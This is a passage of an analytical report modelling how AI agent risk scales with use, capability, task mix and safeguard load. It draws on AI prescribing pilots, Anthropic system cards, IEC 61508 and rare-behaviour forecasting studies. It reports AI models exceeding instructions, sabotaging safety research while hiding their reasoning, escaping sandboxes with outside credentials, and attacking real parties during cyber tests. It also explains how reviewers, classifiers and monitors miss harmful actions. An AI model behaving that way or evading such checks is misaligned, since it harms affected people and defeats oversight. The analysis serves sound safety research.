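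To advance, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and restores physician review of every case. The page gives the same weekly and monthly intervals, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow its safety protocol and all parties to sign any amendment.

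The pilot changes m but leaves the AI's actions largely the same. The AI chooses only from approved creams and gels at every stage, so reducing review does not give it longer or more varied jobs, as it can for a coding agent. If the initiating event is an unsuitable prescription, two physicians can stop it in the first stage. From the second stage on, no physician sees the prescription before the patient does, so a later review can only limit how long the patient uses the wrong treatment.

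Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. If physicians in Utah objected to about 4 prescriptions in 100, they could correct all four in the first stage before they went out. In the second stage, all four would go out, and a physician would normally see them within a week. Under 10% sampling, no physician would see most of them unless the patient reported a problem. Many of these prescriptions would be harmless, since acne creams are low-risk and physicians also disagree with one another.

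A requirement of no serious adverse events is weaker than it looks with so few patients. A serious harm that struck one patient in 200 would have a 61% chance of being absent from the first 100 patients, and an 8% chance of being absent from the first 500. During the first stage, physicians also catch mistakes before anyone is hurt, so an absence of harm is partly evidence of how well the physicians check the AI. The state can learn more about the AI itself from the agreement rate, because physicians record their objections whether or not a patient would have come to harm.

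Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, shows that such a plan can limit autonomy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, although nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal recommendations. In 97% of cases at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate, so some objections reflected differences between doctors.

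The state later tightened the conditions for leaving that phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could ask to move on. It now needs 250 within each group of medications, and each group advances separately. Under the old rule, reviews of common drugs could have ended the supervision of drugs that physicians had hardly checked.

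## How harder and higher-stakes tasks change the chance of failure

Nolla Health's AI does the same narrow job at every stage of the Utah pilot, but the coding firm's customers are likely to give a better agent harder work. Agents fail more often on harder tasks, so the firm's overall failure rate can rise even if the new model is more reliable than the old one on every kind of task.

Suppose that the firm sorts its tasks into easy and hard, and counts a failure whenever the agent does not finish a task properly.

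| Tasks | Version A: share | Version A: failure rate | Version B: share | Version B: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 1.9% | 100% | 3.2% |

Version B fails half as often as version A on easy tasks and half as often on hard ones. Its overall rate is higher because most of its tasks are hard:

Version A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

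Version B: 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.2%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A customer who kept delegating version A's mix of tasks would see the failure rate fall to 0.95%. Across all customers, version B fails more often than version A once hard tasks make up more than about 31% of the total.

Most failures are not destructive. If one failed task in 190 involves a destructive command, version A's 1.9% failure rate gives the q of 0.0001 used so far. Version B's 3.2% gives about 0.00017, so 200,000 tasks a year would produce about 34 destructive commands instead of 20. This assumes failures on easy and hard tasks are equally likely to be destructive.

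The customers' engineers also made mistakes when they did the hard tasks, so not all of the harm from the extra commands is new to the customers. F counts only the harm from the agent. A customer deciding whether to delegate a task would need to compare that harm with the harm its engineers would have caused.

### Separating better rates from a harder mix

The overall rate rose by 1.3 points. The amount the analyst attributes to harder tasks depends on which change comes first in the calculation. If the switch to version B, the better model, comes first, it lowers the rate by 0.95 points, and the harder task mix then adds 2.25. If the change in task mix comes first, it adds 4.5 points, and the switch to version B then removes 3.2.

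The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a solution in 1955. She was comparing death rates between populations. A country can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if its people are less likely to die at every age, because more of them are old. Her method gives the average of the two orders of calculation:

Effect of rates = sum of (average share × change in failure rate)

Effect of mix = sum of (change in share × average failure rate)

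For the firm, the average shares are 65% easy and 35% hard, and the average failure rates are 0.75% and 7.5%. That gives

Rates: 0.65 × (−0.5) + 0.35 × (−5) = −2.075 points

Mix: (−0.5) × 0.75 + 0.5 × 7.5 = +3.375 points

and the two add up to the 1.3-point rise.

This calculation doesn't show what caused the changes. Customers probably sent more hard tasks because version B failed at them less often. If so, capability caused both the lower failure rate on hard tasks and the increase in their number.

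The result also depends on how the firm defines its difficulty categories. "Hard" might mean a four-hour job for version A's customers and a two-day job for version B's. Version B would then have a higher failure rate on "hard" tasks because its tasks are longer, and it would look less reliable than it is. The firm could detect this mistake by running both versions on the same tasks.

Shares also don't show changes in volume. Suppose customers keep delegating the same 180,000 easy tasks and add hard ones until the hard tasks make up 60% of the total. N rises from 200,000 to 450,000, and failures rise from 3,800 to 14,400 a year, although the failure rate is the same 3.2% calculated earlier.

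Hard tasks are often hard because they take many steps. The 5% covers a whole task, so an analyst who has already sorted tasks by difficulty should not raise q a second time to account for longer runs.

### Which tasks go wrong

To apply Kitagawa's method to a real model, an analyst needs each task category's share of all tasks and its failure rate. The Codex figures on day-long jobs count users, not tasks, so they do not supply the shares.

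In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as highly capable, but not fully reliable, on many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, and as reliable on a smaller set of simpler tasks. This fits METR's finding that agents are reliable only on tasks much shorter than the longest they can sometimes complete. However, Anthropic gives no failure rate for either set of tasks, which limits the usefulness of this evidence.

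Other kinds of difficulty matter besides length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model rarely tried to get around restrictions, and did so most often when it lacked access that the task required or when an outage or a bug stood in its way. Staff also noticed that the final version sometimes pressed on when it should have waited for a person. A short job with a missing password may therefore be more dangerous than a long one for which the agent has everything it needs. When counting destructive commands, the invented firm might learn more by sorting tasks by whether the agent gets stuck than by how long they take.

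The mix of tasks in a test may also differ from the mix in use. Before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, a small team spent 24 hours looking for signs of misalignment, or behaviour that departs from the developer's intentions. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons: the tests rarely reproduced very long sessions, the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a small sample, and a small group of testers could not match the variety of everyday work.

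An analyst can reweight a test's results to match real use if the test covers every category of task, but reweighting cannot supply a failure rate for a category the test left out.

### The mountain guide

In its system card, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview, which it released only to a small group of partners, its best-aligned model on essentially every dimension it can measure. But it also thinks the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released.

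Anthropic explains this by analogy with a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow them to more remote and dangerous places. The added danger of these climbs can outweigh the guide's greater care.

The seasoned guide is still the safer choice on any given climb, just as version B is safer on any given task. The harder climbs correspond to a harder task mix. Remoteness makes an accident worse and puts rescuers further away, so they are less likely to prevent a death. The analogy does not cover the number of climbs, which would correspond to N.

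The company then gives three reasons why greater capability increases risk, and they affect different terms:

| Reason | Effect | Term |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly | More damage per event | Severity |
| It often chooses methods that users find less intuitive | Casual oversight catches less | m |
| Users give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, and watch it less closely | Fewer checks, and riskier work | m and the task mix |

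The model's skill at cybersecurity increases severity, the damage the model could do. In its risk assessment, Anthropic adds that the same skill makes the model better at working around restrictions, which raises m. An analyst can include both effects, provided that each is supported by separate evidence.

None of the three reasons implies that the model is more likely to misbehave on a given task. Anthropic believes it is less likely to, and attributes the higher number of incidents mainly to the model's wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour in earlier versions. Nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents Anthropic counted in internal use involved those earlier versions.

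The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without failure rates and task shares for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. With those figures, anyone could repeat the calculation that gave −2.075 and +3.375 for the invented firm.

### Counting stakes once

One of the incidents shows why severity needs its own term. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. This counts as one destructive action, just as wrongly stopping a single colleague's job would.

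Let S stand for severity, the average damage from one harmful event. The expected damage per year is then

F × S = N × q × m × S.

Suppose the invented firm's customers need 10 hours to rebuild a small database and 500 to rebuild a large one. Under version A, 5% of the 2.8 losses a year involve a large database, so the average loss takes 34.5 hours to rebuild and the yearly total is about 97 hours. Customers then trust version B with more of their large databases, and 20% of losses now involve a large one. If F stays at 2.8, the average loss takes 108 hours to rebuild and the yearly total rises to about 302.

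The number of losses and the probabilities in F have not changed. A reviewer is no more likely to miss a command that deletes a hospital's records just because the records matter more. An analyst who also doubled q because "the stakes are higher" would count the large databases twice and get 605 hours.

Higher stakes can affect the probabilities indirectly. Customers may review work on important systems more carefully, which lowers m, or attackers may take more interest in those systems, which raises q. Each effect needs its own evidence.

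The average does not show that losses of a large database rise from 0.14 a year, or one every seven years, to 0.56, or one in less than two years. If the firm counted only those losses as harm, the change would appear in F instead of S. Either approach works, but F and S have to refer to the same set of events.

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview takes reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but these actions tend to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. In this report's notation, q fell and S rose. If the frequency of harm halved, severity would have to more than double for the expected damage to increase. Anthropic does not quantify the change in severity, so we cannot tell from the system card which effect was larger.

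### Attempting harm and succeeding

The April risk assessment has a structure close to q and m. Anthropic reasons that a model can cause harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds. The company estimates the risk of an attempt from evidence about the model's alignment, and the risk of success from evidence about monitoring and security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar division between the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and the claim that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

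The match with q and m is imperfect, because an attempt can fail without any safeguard stopping it. A weak model may lack the skill to carry it out, and a more capable model fails this way less often. An analyst who treats the attempt as the initiating event has to account for this, either by counting only competent attempts in q or by including incompetence in m as one of the reasons attempts fail. In the second case, m rises with capability even if every safeguard works as well as before.

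Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This judgment covers a narrower set of events than the invented firm's lost databases. It concentrates on actions that could greatly increase the chance of later, major harm, and excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. For example, it would not cover an agent that deleted a database because it misread a file name.

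The verdict is also Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and it gives no frequency, so "higher" could mean 10% higher or ten times higher. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying "very low". The second half of the verdict goes against that interest, which makes it somewhat easier to believe.

Later risk ratings are hard to compare. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 was less capable than the company's best models, so "higher" there refers to a different baseline. In September, Anthropic changed its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after the disclosure of several incidents. A rating can rise because assessors have become less certain, even if the frequency of harm hasn't changed. Stating a probability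 curve over possible frequencies, as Kaplan does, would show the difference, since greater uncertainty would widen the curve.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such ratings "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He is unimpressed by this method but thinks it usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low.

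Anthropic forecasts that it would probably assign a higher risk rating to a much more capable model with the same tendencies as Mythos Preview. Keeping risk low would therefore require improving safeguards faster rather than just maintaining the existing ones. The forecast depends on tendencies staying the same, but they changed in 2026.

### Unwanted actions from one model to the next

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in scenarios where the model is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and no human is available for guidance. The model took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. Both rates were the lowest among the Claude models and versions tested. Because every scenario makes destructive shortcuts useful for finishing the task, the 0.3% is not an estimate of q for ordinary work.

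The company also took records of real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had each model choose what to do next. Mythos Preview was less destructive in sessions from either model, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which model the sessions came from. The choice of tasks can therefore affect a comparison even when both models are given the same ones.

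In one outside test, however, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. The testers gave models a record in which an AI research agent had already begun to compromise safety research in small ways, and checked whether the models would continue undermining the research. An early version of Mythos Preview did so in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

When Mythos Preview carried on, its output also failed to match its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. If the 65% applies to the early version, that version continued and obscured what it was doing in about 8% of cases, roughly fifty times the rate for Opus 4.6. A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning would miss more of these cases, so the mismatch also affects m. However, the setup was artificial, because no model tried to compromise the research without such a start.

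Claude Mythos 5, a later model, did worse in a different setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the model's hacking skills on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

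In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people after concluding, for invalid reasons, that they were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the team found similar results in other companies' models.

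By November the trend had reversed. Anthropic's tests included scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

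Mythos 5.2 is also the more capable model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. If q in ordinary use had fallen by the same proportion, the number of tasks could have grown more than twelvefold without causing more initiating events.

The actual fall may be smaller. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

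These results come from different tests, so they don't form a single series from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. Still, the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to misbehave. Anthropic had warned in April that alignment is very sensitive to the details of a model's final training. Analysts therefore have to measure q again for each release, because they can't infer it from a benchmark score or the previous model's record.

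The figure also depends on which event the test counts. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's evaluation of what models do when a weakened sandbox leaves something useful within reach. Recent Claude models reached outside it in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. If the initiating event is misuse of what lies outside, q should account for the restraint a model shows after reaching it, because no safeguard has acted.

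The way a model is deployed can change these rates without any change to the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would reduce a rate of one in three to about 1.3%. They recommend, among other things, telling the model the sandbox's purpose and rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses. A model that stays inside because it knows the rules has a lower q. They also used the evaluation to tune Anthropic's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. When auto mode blocks a harmful action, the initiating event has already happened, so the improvement is counted in m.

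## What happens to safeguards as demand rises

In the invented firm's calculations so far, each safeguard has had a fixed chance of failing, however much work passed through it. The human reviewer missed one destructive command in ten, whether five requests came in a day or five hundred. Real reviewers run out of time and attention, so m can itself depend on N:

F = N × q × m(N).

If N doubles and m rises by half as a result, F triples. Growth in use belongs in the formula twice, because agents issue more destructive commands and each command gets less scrutiny.

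The harmful items a safeguard has to stop are usually a small part of a reviewer's workload. Reviewers can't tell in advance which items are harmful, so they have to check the harmless ones too.

### A review team with a fixed capacity

Suppose that a team can check 1,000 items a day and misses 5% of the harmful items it checks. One item in a hundred is harmful. On a day with 800 items the team checks everything, and 5% of the 8 harmful items get through, an average of 0.4. On a day with 4,000 items it has time for only a quarter of them. If it picks that quarter at random and lets the rest through unchecked, the share of harmful items that pass is

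m = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.7625, or 76.25%.

Of the 40 harmful items, 30.5 get through. Harm has grown about 76-fold while the workload has grown fivefold, because λ rose by a factor of 5 and m by a factor of 15.25.

Harmless work alone can overload the team. If the extra 3,200 items were all harmless, 8 harmful items would still arrive each day, but 6.1 of them would pass instead of 0.4. If instead the total stayed at 800 and harmful items rose from 8 to 40, m would stay at 5% and only 2 would pass. A firm that counted destructive commands but not review requests could miss the more dangerous change.

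The team can do better by checking the riskiest items first. If s is the share of harmful items that reach a reviewer, then m = 1 − 0.95 × s. The results for a day with 4,000 items depend heavily on how good the sorting is:

| How the team picks 1,000 of 4,000 items | Harmful items checked | m | Harmful items that pass | Compared with 800 items a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sorting | 40 of 40 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 5 times |
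| Good sorting | 36 of 40 | 0.145 | 5.8 | 14.5 times |
| At random | 10 of 40 | 0.7625 | 30.5 | 76 times |
| Misleading sorting | 4 of 40 | 0.905 | 36.2 | 90.5 times |

Even perfect sorting only keeps m from rising, so harm still grows in proportion to use. Misleading sorting is worse than no sorting, and it could arise if the team ranked items by how unusual they looked and the harmful ones looked routine, or if attackers learned how the team ranks items.

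The team could also hold every item until someone has checked it. Only 0.5 harmful items a day would then get through, but the backlog would grow by 3,000 items a day, and customers would probably press for an exemption. Alternatively, the team could check all 4,000 items quickly. This would catch more harmful items than carefully checking a random quarter, as long as rushed reviewers miss fewer than 76.25% of harmful items, which seems easy to achieve.

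### Approval fatigue

In the one large test available, users of coding agents did not review permission prompts closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

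Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the approval rate doesn't measure how often users approve harmful ones. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they are willing to disagree when a request is rarer and covers more. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

Anthropic measured the miss rate directly by having a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught the command 13.6% of the time, a miss rate of 86.4%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

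The miss rate therefore rose from about 83% to 95%, which is only 14% more harm per dangerous command. Fatigue within the session can explain that rise, but not why the testers missed five in six dangerous commands at the start. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, may explain part of the early misses. The setting may also explain part of them, since the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose.

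If the invented firm's reviewers missed 86.4% of destructive commands instead of 10%, m for supervised tasks would be 0.432, close to the 0.5 for tasks with no reviewer. Version A would then cause 8.9 losses a year instead of 2.8. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which an AI classifier labels each action as safe or risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. Adding human review would have helped very little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

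Anthropic sells the product. In an earlier test, the classifier did worse, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real internal sessions, often because it treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic wrote at the time that someone who carefully checks every action might lose some safety by switching to the classifier. The company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

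Such a classifier can also choose which items people review. Auto mode's fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in that small sample. With the same error rates, it would send the review team about 337 harmless and 37 harmful items out of 4,000, well within the team's capacity. If reviewers still caught 95% of the harmful items they checked, m would be about 0.11. Using auto mode's slower second stage instead of people cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

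### Low and high demand in IEC 61508

Engineers who design emergency valves and automatic shutdown systems have long had to account for how demand affects failure. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, distinguishes three modes of operation, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). A low-demand safety function acts only when needed, at most once a year. A high-demand function also acts only when needed, but more than once a year. A continuous function keeps equipment safe as part of normal operation.

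In low-demand mode, engineers use the average probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to m. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives the simplified formula

average probability of failure = failure rate × test interval / 2.

If a device fails at a rate of 0.02 per year and engineers test it once a year, the probability that it has failed unnoticed rises from 0 just after a test to 0.02 just before the next. The average over the year is 0.01. At 0.5 demands a year, the harm frequency is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per year.

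At 50 demands a year, the same multiplication gives 0.5 harmful events a year. This result is impossible if the first missed demand reveals the fault and someone repairs the device. Each failure can then cause at most one harmful event, and the device fails only 0.02 times a year, so harmful events cannot exceed 0.02 a year. The multiplication gives a higher figure because it assumes a broken device stays broken until the next test, half a year later on average, and counts all 25 demands it would miss in that time.

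Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* gives an equation that covers both modes, named after Henley and Kumamoto:

harm frequency = failure rate × (1 − e^(−demand rate × test interval / 2)).

For this device, the two calculations start close together and then separate:

| Demands per year | Demands × 0.01 | Henley–Kumamoto equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
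| 5 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.020 |

IEC 61508 therefore rates safeguards in high-demand mode by the frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure per demand. Lundteigen and Rausand explain why in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. When demands are rare, a fault can stay hidden and harmless for a long time, so engineers estimate how likely the device is to be in a failed state when it is needed. When demands are frequent, a fault may lead straight to an accident, so they estimate how often the device fails.

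Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, work through the example of a valve system that has to open when gas pressure gets too high. If engineers judge the system by its probability of failure per demand, a rise from 2 to 20 demands a year means it has to be ten times more reliable and be tested about 36 times a year instead of about 4. That much testing would be hard to organise and could wear out the equipment. The permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, however, doesn't change with demand. The researchers recommend giving some credit for the occasions when the system responds correctly, since each of those is also a test.

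For a device of this kind, the failure probability per demand falls as demand rises. At 50 demands a year it is 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004, far below the original 0.01. For the overloaded review team, the failure probability per demand rises as demand rises.

### Which kind of safeguard an AI system has

If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, the number it lets through grows without limit as harmful requests increase. It lets through an average of 0.5 a year when there are 50 harmful requests, and 50 when there are 5,000. The filter misses these requests even when it is working normally, so there is no fault to repair. The middle column of the table above is correct for such a filter at every level of demand.

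Process engineers make a similar distinction between equipment and people. In a fuel-storage example, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives equipment a failure rate per year but gives operators an error probability per opportunity. An operator who connects the wrong tank once in 200 fills would make 0.25 such errors a year at 50 fills a year, and 0.5 at 100. An AI classifier resembles the operator more than the equipment, because its errors also increase with the number of inputs it checks.

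People can improve a filter after they discover a miss, but only partly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On attacks new to Anthropic, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed and let through about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate m fell from 12% to 7%, but lowering m sets no limit on F.

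AI safeguards can also fail like the device, as when a monitor crashes or someone leaves a filter switched off. The ceiling then depends on somebody noticing the failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this single fault lasted eleven months, and the heavy traffic did not lead anyone to fix it sooner. Few if any of the chats may have been dangerous, but no filter checked those that were. When missed demands leave no visible trace, the analyst should use the table's full 0.5, not 0.02.

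### Repeated attempts and the chance of detection

More attempts at something harmful also give people more chances to notice. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that it catches at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − d)^n.

Even a poor monitor with d = 0.05 would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100 attempts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses this reasoning to argue that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from a misaligned model. According to the report, a model that set out to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times. Anthropic would be monitoring many of those attempts, and staff would probably detect at least one and then act to prevent the harm.

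The argument is strong when harm requires a long series of undetected steps. If each step has a 5% chance of being detected (d = 0.05), a plan of 100 steps would escape detection only 0.6% of the time. The argument fails for a single irreversible action, which would succeed 95% of the time. Anthropic restricts this part of its case to reversible threats and argues separately about irreversible ones, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic had similarly been less reassured about one-off actions than about harm that requires prolonged evasion.

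Some harms, such as deleting databases, fall between these extremes because they are complete in one step but a model may cause them again. With d = 0.05, an average of 19 attempts would go undetected before the first detection. If that detection led to a lasting fix, the average total would stay at 19, and heavier use would only bring those losses sooner. Like the ceiling from IEC 61508, this limit depends on a repair that works.

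In auto mode, Claude Code treats repeated blocked attempts as a warning and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Usually the agent finds a safer method before then. But repetition also gives the agent more chances to succeed. If it kept trying destructive commands and the classifier missed each with an independent probability of 11%, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of the first three got through.

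The formula assumes that each attempt is caught or missed independently of the others, which is itself doubtful. Suppose a monitor always catches half of the possible methods and never catches the other half, so that it catches 50% of attempts on average. If a model picks one method at random and uses it 100 times, the chance that the monitor never catches it is one in two, but the formula would put that chance at practically zero.

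Monitoring also depends on people reviewing the records and acting on what they find. thezvi points out that a model in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. thezvi also doubts that the behaviour leading to a catastrophe would look different from the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If it looked the same, staff could detect it many times without acting on it.

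### Behaviours too rare to appear in testing

Rising use also brings inputs that no one tried during testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts and makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. Growth in N does not change q here, because each prompt is as likely as before to be of this type. But nobody has measured how often the model complies with such prompts, or how often the safeguards catch the result.

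*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such events from small tests. The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the model's answer to that query will be bad, rather than recording only whether a single answer was bad. Even for queries that the model almost always refuses, p tends to be small but above zero.

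They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries. For each of the ten highest scores, they plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high against the score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that these points will often lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least 1.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 6.6%. These correspond to scores of about −1.5 and −1.0, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score. One query in 100,000 should then score at least 0, which corresponds to a p of 37%. We would therefore expect the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 to produce a bad answer more than a third of the time, although no query in the test had a p near that high.

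Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance that at least one of n queries produces a bad answer when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This can be high even if every p is low. With 10,000 queries and a p of 0.0001 for each, it is 63%.

They tested the forecasts on Claude models, using queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a yearly harm frequency, but a forecast that rough can still help a developer decide whether to delay a release.

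The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas real ones can be millions of times larger. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, but in practice users change what they ask as models improve, and attackers adapt.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail badly on real prompts. They used user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompts was too low for all eleven models. The method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that turn out worst. If a dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the test, no method based only on the test data can forecast its effect.

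To fix this, they train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the gap between forecast and result. They allow only changes that lower a prompt's risk score, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3.

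*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but when sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A user who can retry without limit therefore faces a much weaker safeguard than a single test suggests, unless the provider counts the refusals and intervenes.

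Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

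OpenAI has tried to make test prompts more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the company's researchers remove identifying details from past conversations, have a new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. The developer can publish the expected rate of misbehaviour before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. Agents are the hardest case, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding the files and systems the agent was working on.

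*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that replaying past conversations does not solve the problem of very rare events. It introduces RARETRAP, a method that deliberately provokes a rare behaviour and then estimates how often it would occur under ordinary prompts. The paper uses RARETRAP to provoke severe overuse of computing resources across twelve models. The estimated rates varied substantially with the model and the choice of ordinary prompts. A rate estimated from a developer's existing customers may therefore not hold for the customers that a more capable model attracts.

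## How to write frequency and probability terms without double counting

A new model rarely changes only one term in F = N × q × m. When the invented firm moves from version A to version B, customers may delegate more work, the agent may go wrong on fewer tasks, and more tasks may run without a reviewer, all in the same year. These changes affect N, q and m respectively, but the firm's data do not separate them. A yearly count of lost databases reflects all three changes, and a log of commands that ran omits those that a safeguard stopped. An analyst who multiplies such figures without checking what each already includes can easily count the same effect twice.

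### The order of the calculation

Four decisions, taken in order, prevent most of these errors.

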